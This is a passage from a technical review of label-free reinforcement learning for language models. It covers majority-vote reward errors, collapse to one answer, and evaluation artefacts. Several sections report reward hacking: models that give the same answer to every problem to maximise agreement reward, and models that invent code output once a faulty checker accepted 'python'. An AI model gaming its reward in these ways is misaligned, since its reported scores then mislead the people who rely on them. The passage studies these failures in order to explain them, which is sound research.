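where E⊥ is at right angles to the gold update. They call β the shrinkage. At β = 0.2, the majority-vote update goes only 80% as far in the gold direction. Misdirection is the relative size of the sideways part, R⊥ = ‖E⊥‖/‖G_gold‖. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection turns the update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

cos(G_mv, G_gold) = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R⊥²)

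which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

How large the misdirection becomes depends on how the errors from different problems add up. A walker who takes 100 one-metre steps north ends up 100 metres away. If every step goes in a random direction, the typical distance is only about 10 metres, the square root of 100. In general, for B vectors with root-mean-square length s and average pairwise alignment ρ,

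‖sum‖² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, the length of the sum grows with √B, as in the random walk. With a positive ρ, it eventually grows in proportion to B, and the shared direction begins to dominate at about B = 1/ρ. Wilson and colleagues apply this formula to the errors and to the gold gradients, and the ratio is

R⊥² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of problems with a wrong majority, and the subscripts e and g stand for the errors and the gold gradients. If the errors have no shared direction (ρ_e = 0), misdirection falls towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the share of wrong labels. If the errors do share a direction, misdirection levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

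The table shows this calculation for a case where half the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients both have a typical length of 1, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | Length of gold update | Length of errors, ρ_e = 0 | Misdirection | Length of errors, ρ_e = 0.02 | Misdirection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.62 | 3.0 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 0.47 | 7.2 | 0.60 |
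| 256 | 39.5 | 11.3 | 0.29 | 21.3 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 | 148 | 22.6 | 0.15 | 75.8 | 0.51 |

The proposition covers only misdirection. More wrong labels can also mean more shrinkage, and if β reaches 1, none of the gold update is left. This may be why Zhu and Kang saw so little benefit when every label was wrong.

### Measuring the gradients

To test the account, Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem and kept only problems with both correct and incorrect rollouts, because gold labels would produce no update on the rest. They stored a compressed gradient for every rollout. The update under any reward is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could compare rewards on identical samples.

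Most of a gradient is specific to its problem, so even two gold updates from different problems point in somewhat different directions. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and measured three cosines: majority vote on one half against gold on the other (X), gold against gold (Y), and majority vote against majority vote (Z). The corrected cosine

c = X / √(YZ)

estimates how well the majority-vote and gold directions would agree in a very large batch. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00.

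| Untrained model | Gold vs gold | Majority vote vs gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

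A true cosine can't exceed 1, so estimates above 1 are due to sampling error. On all five models, there is no detectable difference between the direction of the majority-vote update and the direction of the gold-label update, although the intervals for the two Llama models are also consistent with a small difference.

The pairwise alignments support the explanation. On Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had an average pairwise cosine of 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.0066 on those with a wrong one. The errors averaged 0.0004 and 0.0002 respectively, about the same as for a random reward. Over B problems, the summed errors grew roughly as B^0.5, like a random walk, while the exponent for the gold gradients rose from 0.58 in small batches to 0.87 at about 150 problems. Across three models, the shared direction began to dominate at between 37 and 66 problems, well below the 256 used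 in each training step.

A wrong label also has little influence on the model's output for its own problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the output for that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 or more, the problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong but some rollouts were right. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the full update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

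In batches of eight, a problem's own share was between 3% and 30%, so wrong labels matter more when batches are small. Because one problem's gradient strongly affects another, the transfer in He and colleagues' single-problem runs is also less surprising. Those runs show that updates carry over between problems, but they don't show that errors cancel, because the batch contained no other problems.

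### The pattern of errors matters more than their rate

Suppose each gold reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips at random with probability ε. Its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_gold, where G_gold is the expected update with unflipped rewards. Flipping 20% of rewards at random therefore shrinks the expected update by 40% without changing its direction.

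Wilson and colleagues compared flipping rewards at random with flipping them by a rule. The rule flipped the same share of rewards, but always those of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, so the errors favoured short responses on every problem. All the figures in the table come from the same rollouts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Rollouts with a wrong reward | Corrected cosine with gold |
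| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold, about 10% flipped at random | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, about 10% flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer of one random rollout as the label | 18.9% | 0.961 |
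| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| INTUITOR | – | 0.902 |
| INTUITOR, length controlled | – | 0.969 |

When 20% of rewards are wrong, the update keeps its direction if the errors are random, but loses most of its alignment with the gold-label update if they follow the length rule. When 30% are wrong and the errors follow the length rule, the update points slightly away from the gold-label update.

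Using one random rollout's answer as the label rewards each answer, on average, in proportion to its frequency. EMPO's reward equals that average, so its expected update probably also deviates slightly from the update gold labels would give, at least before GRPO rescales the advantages. Both methods favour frequent answers on every problem, whereas a majority vote, as Wilson and colleagues point out, gives wrong rewards only on problems whose most common answer is wrong, and those errors have little in common from one problem to the next.

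Results for INTUITOR's self-certainty reward vary much more between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, its corrected cosine was 0.536, or 0.959 after controlling for response length. This fits the immediate failure that Zhao and colleagues saw on that model, where the reward strengthened a tendency to continue into an unrelated problem. On the two Llama models, the length-controlled figures were only 0.79 and 0.76.

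How much harm the errors do depends on their size as well as on how strongly they share a direction, as the factor s_e/s_g in the formula implies. The learned reward model had the most strongly aligned errors of any reward in the table, yet its corrected cosine was 0.982.

### Faulty rewards in full training runs

These comparisons concern single updates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of error in full training runs. They built faults into the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps on adding and subtracting decimals, so that they always knew the correct answer.

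Moderate random errors by the checker slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy, although OLMo ended lower when the checker rejected half of all correct answers. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When it accepted any response containing "python", the models learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

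Another result closely fits the idea of a shared direction. Training levelled off when the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the interval so that it extended only above or only below the right answer. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided interval steadily pushes the model towards over- or underestimation.

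Systematic errors in the labels can misdirect early updates but do little lasting harm if the model can move to responses that the errors don't affect. In one run, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but it also shows that tolerance for random errors has limits. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, whereas Qwen2.5-7B lost about four points on MATH-500 when 40% were flipped. In another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

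Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement over whether noise is harmless to the kind of noise studied. Wrong labels that follow the model's own errors do more harm than random flips, which do little. Zhu and Kang found that such labels lowered scores by 1.5 points on average when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Wrong majority answers are always the model's own errors, so these losses are probably a better guide to majority-vote training than the results with random flips. The losses don't contradict Wilson and colleagues' measurements, because Zhu and Kang went through the data three times with fixed labels. The same error could therefore recur, even if it cancelled against others within a batch.

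### From one update to a whole run

In Wilson and colleagues' training runs, gold and majority labels moved the model in nearly the same direction at each step but produced different final models. Qwen3-4B-Base reached a maj@64 of 84.5% on MATH-500 with gold labels and 77.2% with majority labels. The gap was already visible at step 10 on the 134 hardest problems, where two runs with gold labels reached 58.5% and 59.5% and two with majority labels reached 54.5% and 53.7%. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not clearly narrow the gap, so errors in the direction of individual steps are probably not the cause.

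Errors from different steps may instead add up. Over nine steps of the majority-vote run, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. Their sum grew with an exponent of 0.594. Giving each step's error a random sign, which removes any consistent direction, lowered the exponent to 0.540. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than a random walk (p = 0.005), though much more slowly than the gold signal, which had an exponent of 0.762. Even a small error component in a consistent direction could matter over hundreds of steps.

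The evidence that the two directions agree is also weaker during training than for untrained models. At step 20, the corrected cosine was 1.000 and misdirection had fallen from 0.43 at the start to 0.24. But at step 10, even two gold updates from different problems agreed so poorly that the researchers could not calculate a reliable corrected cosine, and they have no explanation for this.

Leaving out problems without a gold signal also makes the majority vote look better. On some of these problems every rollout was wrong, so the vote could only reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 problems in the first batch, the corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The update's component in the gold direction also grew, so its cosine with the gold update fell only from about 0.93 to 0.89.

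All these training runs lasted at most 26 steps and used a single Qwen model without a KL penalty. The entropy of the majority-vote run rose sharply after step 15, but the researchers did not analyse this rise. They also compared raw gradients, whereas the optimiser rescales each parameter's gradient before applying it, which can change the direction of the update.

Within those limits, the run with majority labels corrected some answers to problems outside its training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps, 13 of these (20%) had a correct one, whereas resampling alone would change 7%. Only three of the other 68 problems changed from right to wrong.

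Lin and colleagues found the opposite, with many more problems damaged than learned. Gupta and Joshi put the pooled figures at 21.6% lost and 0.7% newly learned. There are doubts about those counts, and the training setups also differed. Lin and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on the same problems they used to test them. Wilson and colleagues trained on about 5,000 problems from a set of 29,000, so they had no need to repeat any, and their test problems were almost entirely separate.

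This difference also limits how well their account explains the earlier results. Zuo and colleagues' improvement from 66.4% to 85.2% came from ten passes through the same 500 problems, and an error can recur on each pass. The gain that He and colleagues found with 32 problems is even harder for it to explain, because the batch was too small for errors to cancel much and nearly every label was wrong. That gain probably came more from better formatting and general sharpening than from errors cancelling.

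### Shared misconceptions

Wilson and colleagues predict that majority-vote training should fail where a model makes the same mistake on many problems. Suppose a model treats log(a + b) as equal to log a + log b, and this mistake decides the majority answer on a large share of its training problems. Each wrong label would reward traces that use the false rule. The errors would add up across problems as the gold signal does, so a larger batch would not remove them. Errors could also accumulate if training repeatedly returns to the same problems.

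They tested the prediction with an artificial length rule instead of real misconceptions. The closest evidence from full training runs is the one-sided intervals in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Competition mathematics may also be a favourable case, because a model can make many unrelated errors there. In subjects where many people share a false belief, a model that learned from their writing is more likely to repeat one error across many questions.

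Wilson and colleagues recommend using varied, fresh problems and labels from the current model, so that errors don't push the model in the same direction. At step 20, labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model, but they produced only 63% of the update that gold labels would give, compared with 98% for the current model's labels.

One cannot tell from the votes alone whether the errors share a direction, because measuring an error means comparing the update with the one that gold labels would give. The researchers compared updates on 151 to 636 usable problems per model, so a few hundred labelled problems might be enough to check a new subject before training on it without labels.

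## Why long training on many problems collapses

Wilson and colleagues' runs were short, but majority-vote training usually collapses over several hundred steps on thousands of problems. In measured collapses, accuracy falls far below that of the original model's majority vote, sometimes almost to zero, because the model comes to give the same answer to every problem. Sharpening alone would leave accuracy near that of the original majority vote.

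### From early gains to a fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues gave the first detailed account of such a collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems at each step, with 32 rollouts per problem and a fresh majority vote each time. They did this separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 past AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. They also trained on each set with gold labels. They tested on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

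Peak accuracy was about double that of the untrained model on all three training sets. Training on the MATH and AIME problems gave a peak that matched training with gold labels to within statistical error. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that gold labels eventually reached. It then fell steeply while the gold-label run kept improving. Accuracy also fell steeply when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

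At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes almost 1,100 steps. The decline therefore began during the first pass, so it did not depend on repeated problems.

The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the untrained model both jumped when accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximises the reward, since the sampled answers always match if the model always gives the same one.

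*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar fall for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base when trained on MATH. The accuracy of the majority answer also dropped sharply, so the labels got worse along with the individual samples.

### One answer for every problem

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the answers converge. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per problem. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The maximum reward appears to be 2, with one point for agreement and one for a readable answer. By the end, nearly every rollout gave the answer 1. This is the true answer to about 2.4% of the problems, so the final accuracy is what a model would score by always answering 1.

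The reasoning trace can stay sound while this happens. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the model had to add the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes. It found −2/3 and −1 and correctly added them to get −5/3, but gave 1 as its final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science problems. On one problem, the model worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, and on another it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. It answered 0 both times and received full reward.

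In Ye and colleagues' majority-vote run, the KL divergence from the untrained model rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. They explain this with a simplified model in which each possible answer k has a bias bₖ, a number that raises or lowers the probability of that answer on every problem. Ignoring the KL penalty, an update on one problem with G rollouts changes the bias in proportion to

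Δbₖ ∝ (1/G) × sum of the advantages of the rollouts that answered k

In the earlier example with eight rollouts on problem A, the four that answered 12 had an advantage of +1 and the other four had −1. The bias for 12 therefore rises by 0.5 units, while the biases for 10 and 8 fall by 0.375 and 0.125. This makes 12 slightly more likely on every other problem too, which raises its chance of winning the next vote there. Once every rollout on every problem gives the same answer, all advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the model.

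A KL penalty does little to prevent this. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens increases it much less than changing a whole reasoning trace does.

A similar failure can occur outside mathematics. Ye and colleagues trained a model on open-ended writing tasks and rewarded low entropy in the answer, and the model soon answered nearly every prompt with three dots.

### What delays or prevents collapse

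He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, they varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The number of training problems made a clearer difference. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step.

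| Problems in the training set | Passes through the set | Outcome after 600 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

They repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with three random seeds. For this model, collapse began at a set size somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, although training on the smaller sets might also have become unstable in a longer run. The stable runs also repeated each problem most often.

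Shafayat et al. conjecture that small sets are stable because the votes on them soon become unanimous, which effectively ends training, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes are split. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the untrained model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which seems a small difference for such different outcomes.

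Few problems do not guarantee good results, however. The AIME 2025 run in which accuracy fell to zero used only 30.

Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. He et al. compared two base models with fine-tuned models from the same families. Reward accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning traces stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved before collapsing later. Both base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones.

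Larger models may decline less sharply. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes through the MATH problems, its score rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1% by the end.

Training on easier problems also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes, and accuracy was comparable to that of gold-label training on all of DAPO. They chose the problems either by how often the untrained model solved them or by the share of votes its majority answer received. The second method needs no gold labels. A third of DAPO is about 5,800 problems, more than ten times as many as He and colleagues' smallest unstable set, so the number of problems alone does not determine whether training collapses.

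Shafayat and colleagues found training more stable with fixed labels from the untrained model. With these labels, a constant answer earns reward only on the few problems where it matches the stored label. Another option is to stop training early. Gold labels for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set.

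### The model collapse step

He and colleagues propose predicting how much a model would gain from training with gold labels by measuring how long it takes to collapse without them. Their measure, the model collapse step, is the training step at which reward accuracy under a majority-vote reward drops below 1%. By then, almost every rollout gets a reward of 1 for an answer that would get 0 if checked against the gold label. They reason that a model takes longer to collapse if it tends to be more confident when it is correct, and that such a model is also a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning.

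They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they also measured the improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with gold labels. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The step at which a model collapsed predicted its gain better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1. That difference can be measured without training, but it is misleading on multiple-choice questions, where guessing alone brings pass@256 close to 100%.

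Models collapse sooner when trained with very small mini-batches, but their ranking does not change much. The seven models trained this way collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He et al. estimate that these runs needed 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with gold labels.

The seven values form two widely separated groups, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between them. He et al. also describe the measure as requiring no gold labels, but reward accuracy can't be measured without them, even though the training doesn't need them. A label-free substitute might be the share of rollouts, pooled across all problems, that give the single most common answer.

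### Ding's theory of a shared push

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier proof of much the same convergence result as He and colleagues' theorem. Both proofs explain why sharpening occurs on one problem, but not why different problems end up with the same answer or why the number of problems matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for these two effects.

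Take a problem with two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability of + and z = log(p/(1 − p)) its logit, which is zero when the answers are equally likely. Three rollouts vote, and those that match the majority earn 1. The average push on z, called the drift, is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

To derive this, suppose training uses the rewards directly, without subtracting the group's mean. Two-to-one votes then cancel on average. A unanimous vote for + has probability p³ and pushes z up by 1 − p, while a unanimous vote for − has probability (1 − p)³ and pushes z down by p. The difference, p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p, simplifies to F. GRPO gives the same formula multiplied by √2. The drift is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so training on a single problem concentrates probability on the answer that was already more likely.

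Now let N problems share one parameter v, so that the logit of problem i is zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. The term uᵢ belongs to that problem alone. The shared parameter stands for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number, and the coupling λ measures how strongly it acts. With a learning rate of η, the average change per step is

change in zᵢ = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

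The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which shrinks as N grows because each problem receives only 1/N of the training. The second term comes from the shared parameter and does not shrink with N, because the signal from every problem updates that parameter.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, all with a logit of size a. Their drifts cancel, so the shared parameter stays where it is. Then sampling noise shifts every logit by a small amount w towards +. The average drift becomes about F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F. The shift grows if the slope is positive, because the drift then pushes in the same direction, and dies away if the slope is negative.

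The slope is positive for p between about 0.21 and 0.79, which corresponds to logits between −1.317 and 1.317. Undecided problems therefore amplify a common push, and confident ones damp it. Sharpening gradually carries each problem out of the unstable range, but more slowly when there are more problems, which gives the push more time to grow. Its total growth on a logarithmic scale is

Λ = λ²N ln(F*/F(a))

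where F* ≈ 0.096 is the drift at the edge of the unstable range. In Ding's simulations, the problems on the losing side switch over when Λ exceeds about 2.6, which means that the push has grown roughly 13-fold. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c = 2.6 / (λ² ln(F*/F(a)))

For an initial logit of 0.5, p is 0.62 and F is 0.62 × 0.38 × 0.245 ≈ 0.058. The logarithm of 0.096/0.058 is about 0.51, so with a coupling of 0.1, N_c = 2.6/(0.01 × 0.51), or about 500 problems. The table shows the same calculation for other initial logits.

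| Initial logit | Initial probability of the leading answer | N_c from the formula | N_c in simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 54% | about 160 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 500 | 536 |
| 1.1 | 75% | about 10,100 | 8,740 |
| above 1.317 | above 79% | no collapse | no collapse |

The figure of 500 is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but the match is not confirmation, because the figure depends on choosing a coupling of 0.1. Nobody has measured the coupling in a large language model, and halving it would quadruple N_c. N_c also depends on the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with a variant of Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient. In the simulation, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam at a coupling of 0.2 raised N_c from about 100 to 899.

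The theory fits the other findings better than it fits that number. Base models start with higher entropy, so more of their problems are in the unstable range. Selecting the easiest third of DAPO by vote share leaves out many of the undecided problems.

### Simulations and a small Transformer

Most of Ding's simulations agree with the formula. As the coupling rose from 0.035 to 0.28, N_c fell from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted inverse square. Increasing the batch size 16-fold only about doubled N_c. Populations that began outside the unstable range never collapsed, even in much longer runs. These results show that the approximations in the derivation are sound, but the simulations make the same central assumption as the derivation, that there is a single shared parameter.

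Ding also trained a two-layer Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Brief training with labels brought it to between 82% and 92% accuracy. Ding then continued training without labels, using majority votes over three samples, in 924 runs with different starting models, temperatures and numbers of problems.

In the clearest test, Ding removed the shared direction, which moves all answers together. One version ran the network on each input, ran it again with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. None of the 168 runs with this network collapsed. When Ding added back a shared bias at least as strong as a problem's effect on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. At least in this small network, collapse onto a single answer depends on a shared direction.

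As expected, the unmodified network collapsed more often when it trained on more problems and when it was less certain. With one starting model, none of six runs collapsed on 16 problems, and all six collapsed on 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model less certain, increased the number of collapsed runs from 29 of 42 at temperature 1 to 34 at 2 and 37 at 3.

A real network has many shared directions, so Ding measured how a training step on one problem moves the answers to the others. These measurements form the network's tangent kernel. The kernel contains the coupling that pushes all answers the same way, but it also contains a protective coupling. Through this second coupling, sharpening one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the rest, so problems leave the unstable range sooner. If the protective coupling is strong enough, the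 theory predicts no collapse, however many problems there are.

The initial kernel forecast collapse poorly. It correctly predicted the more common outcome in 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. It did rank the risk well, and in about 87% of pairs of one collapsing and one stable run, it gave the collapsing run the higher risk. But it put the average probability of collapse at 46%, when 71% of runs collapsed. For one confident network, the measured growth factor ln(F*/F) was zero to three decimal places, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

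The collapse happens partly because the kernel changes during training. In one network, the protective coupling, measured relative to the problem-specific part of the kernel, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. But this does not explain the 17 unexpected collapses, because the kernel changed much less in the network where they occurred.

### A bonus for varied answers

If a push towards one answer causes collapse, rewarding variety across problems should prevent it. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus, βH(p̄), where p̄ is the average probability of + over a batch and H is the entropy. The bonus is greatest when the answers in the batch are evenly balanced. It lets the model become more confident on individual problems as long as the batch stays balanced, but counteracts a shift of all the answers in the same direction. According to the theory, a weight β above one half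 always prevents collapse.

In the simulations, the bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy, but in the Transformer it only prevented collapse. Without the bonus, seven of eight Transformer runs ended with one answer for nearly every problem. With β = 0.25, two of eight did, and with β at 0.5 or more, none of 24 did. But accuracy still fell to about chance. The network answered + and − about equally often, with high confidence, according to a rule unrelated to the sums. Ding attributes this to other shared directions, which change many answers at once while keeping the totals of + and − balanced. When the bonus blocks the strongest direction, training moves the network along the next strongest one.

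Someone who monitors only the variety of answers could therefore miss this kind of failure. The bonus also suits only tasks whose true answers are fairly evenly distributed.

### Errors that cancel early and align later

Wilson and colleagues found that errors in the majority labels largely cancel across problems during the first 20 steps, whereas in Ding's theory a push in a direction shared across problems eventually ruins the model. Both can be true, because training can cause the errors to align. Ding's push begins as sampling noise, with an estimated effective size of only 0.02 in the simulations, and would be hard to see in early gradients. The errors would align only once the same wrong answer began to win the majority vote on many problems.

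The choice of tokens to measure may also matter. Wilson and colleagues measured gradients over whole rollouts, which are mostly reasoning. If collapse begins in the answer tokens, as Ye and colleagues' KL measurements suggest, an early common push could be a small part of the total gradient.

Their run already showed some warning signs. The gap between the majority-vote reward and accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the gold-label run it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. Votes became steadily more concentrated, and the share of rollouts with a readable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. Ordinary sharpening could explain the wider gap and the more concentrated votes, so they are not evidence of a shared push.

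Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail when it revisits the same problems so often that errors accumulate, but in He and colleagues' experiments, the runs that repeated problems the most were the stable ones. Repetition may entrench wrong answers to individual problems without making the model give the same answer to every problem, particularly if the votes soon become unanimous, which stops the updates.

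To test whether alignment causes collapse, researchers could train one pretrained model on nested sets of 128 to 16,000 problems until the runs on the larger sets collapse. At regular checkpoints, they would measure the alignment of label errors on fresh problems with gold labels, separately for answer and reasoning tokens. They would also measure the kernel and the share of problems in the unstable range, which Ding considers the most important next step. If Ding is right, alignment should rise before accuracy falls, and only on the larger sets. If the errors stay unaligned until accuracy falls, something else must cause the collapse.

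Further runs could remove the shared component from every update in a language model, as Ding did in the small Transformer. Ye and colleagues came close to this by blocking updates to the answer tokens. Training stayed stable, but their method also removes signals specific to each problem. If removing only the shared component prevented collapse, that would be much stronger evidence for Ding's explanation.

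## How much of the reported gain comes from the method

Scores usually rise before training collapses, in some runs by more than 30 points. The largest rises come from Qwen base models, which have no instruction tuning, on well-known mathematics benchmarks. Better reasoning could explain these rises, but there are other possible causes. The model may have learned to give answers in the format the grader accepts, the researchers may have underestimated its starting score, almost any reward might have raised its score, or the test problems may have been in its earlier training data.

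### Learning to present an answer

Graders for mathematics benchmarks typically look for the final answer in a box, so a correct answer outside the box scores zero. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math base models often don't follow this format and score at or near zero before training, which makes the boost from entropy minimisation large. They published scores for instruction-tuned models, which start much higher. To measure the effect of format, they also trained the same six models with a reward that only checked whether a response followed the required format.

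| Average over six models | Before | Format reward | RENT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 78.3% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| MATH-500 | 58.9% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| AMC | 31.5% | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2% | 9.7% | 12.8% |
| GPQA | 23.5% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

Rewarding format alone produced about 30% of RENT's gain on GSM8K, about 40% on the three sets of competition problems and two thirds on GPQA. Format probably accounts for more of the gain in base models, which follow instructions less well.

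Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed EMPO, tested this in *No Free Lunch*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a confidence reward and checked its MATH-500 responses separately for correctness and format.

| Training step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
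| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A strict grader would report a gain of 28 problems by step 20, although the number of correct answers had fallen by two. By step 40 it had fallen by 30. (The researchers give the last total as 235, but according to their own breakdown that is the number of wrong answers.)

Gains from training with gold labels can also come largely from answer format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) attributes 82% of the gain on subjects outside the training data to format. This is its main result, pooled over 46 comparisons.

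### Starting scores that are too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked the scores that seven popular papers, three of them on confidence rewards, reported for their models before training. Most were well below the figures in Qwen's own releases or in standardised evaluations such as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In several cases, the score reported after training was lower than the untrained model's score under a proper evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suggest that better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature, an equal limit on response length and a few worked examples in the prompt could match such gains without training.

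Their clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Published starting scores for this model are often around 50%, but three independent sources report 63.6%, 64.3% and 64.8%. With 64.3% as the starting score, TTRL's gain to 83.4% shrinks from 36.7 points to 19.1, and the gain that Gao and colleagues reported from minimising entropy on a single prompt shrinks from 25.8 points to 14.5.

These recalculated gains are rough. A reader of the post objected that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training equally, leaving the gain unchanged. An equal rise seems unlikely where the low starting score comes from badly formatted answers, because training largely removes those. Chandak and colleagues agreed with the reader that someone should ideally re-evaluate both models, but as far as they knew, the original researchers had not released the trained ones. The reader concluded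 that the original papers provide too little evidence for their claims, which doesn't mean the claims are false.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps each question in dialogue markers, substantially lowers the base models' accuracy because they never learned to use it. The apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 largely restore the accuracy it already had without the template.

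### Random and wrong rewards

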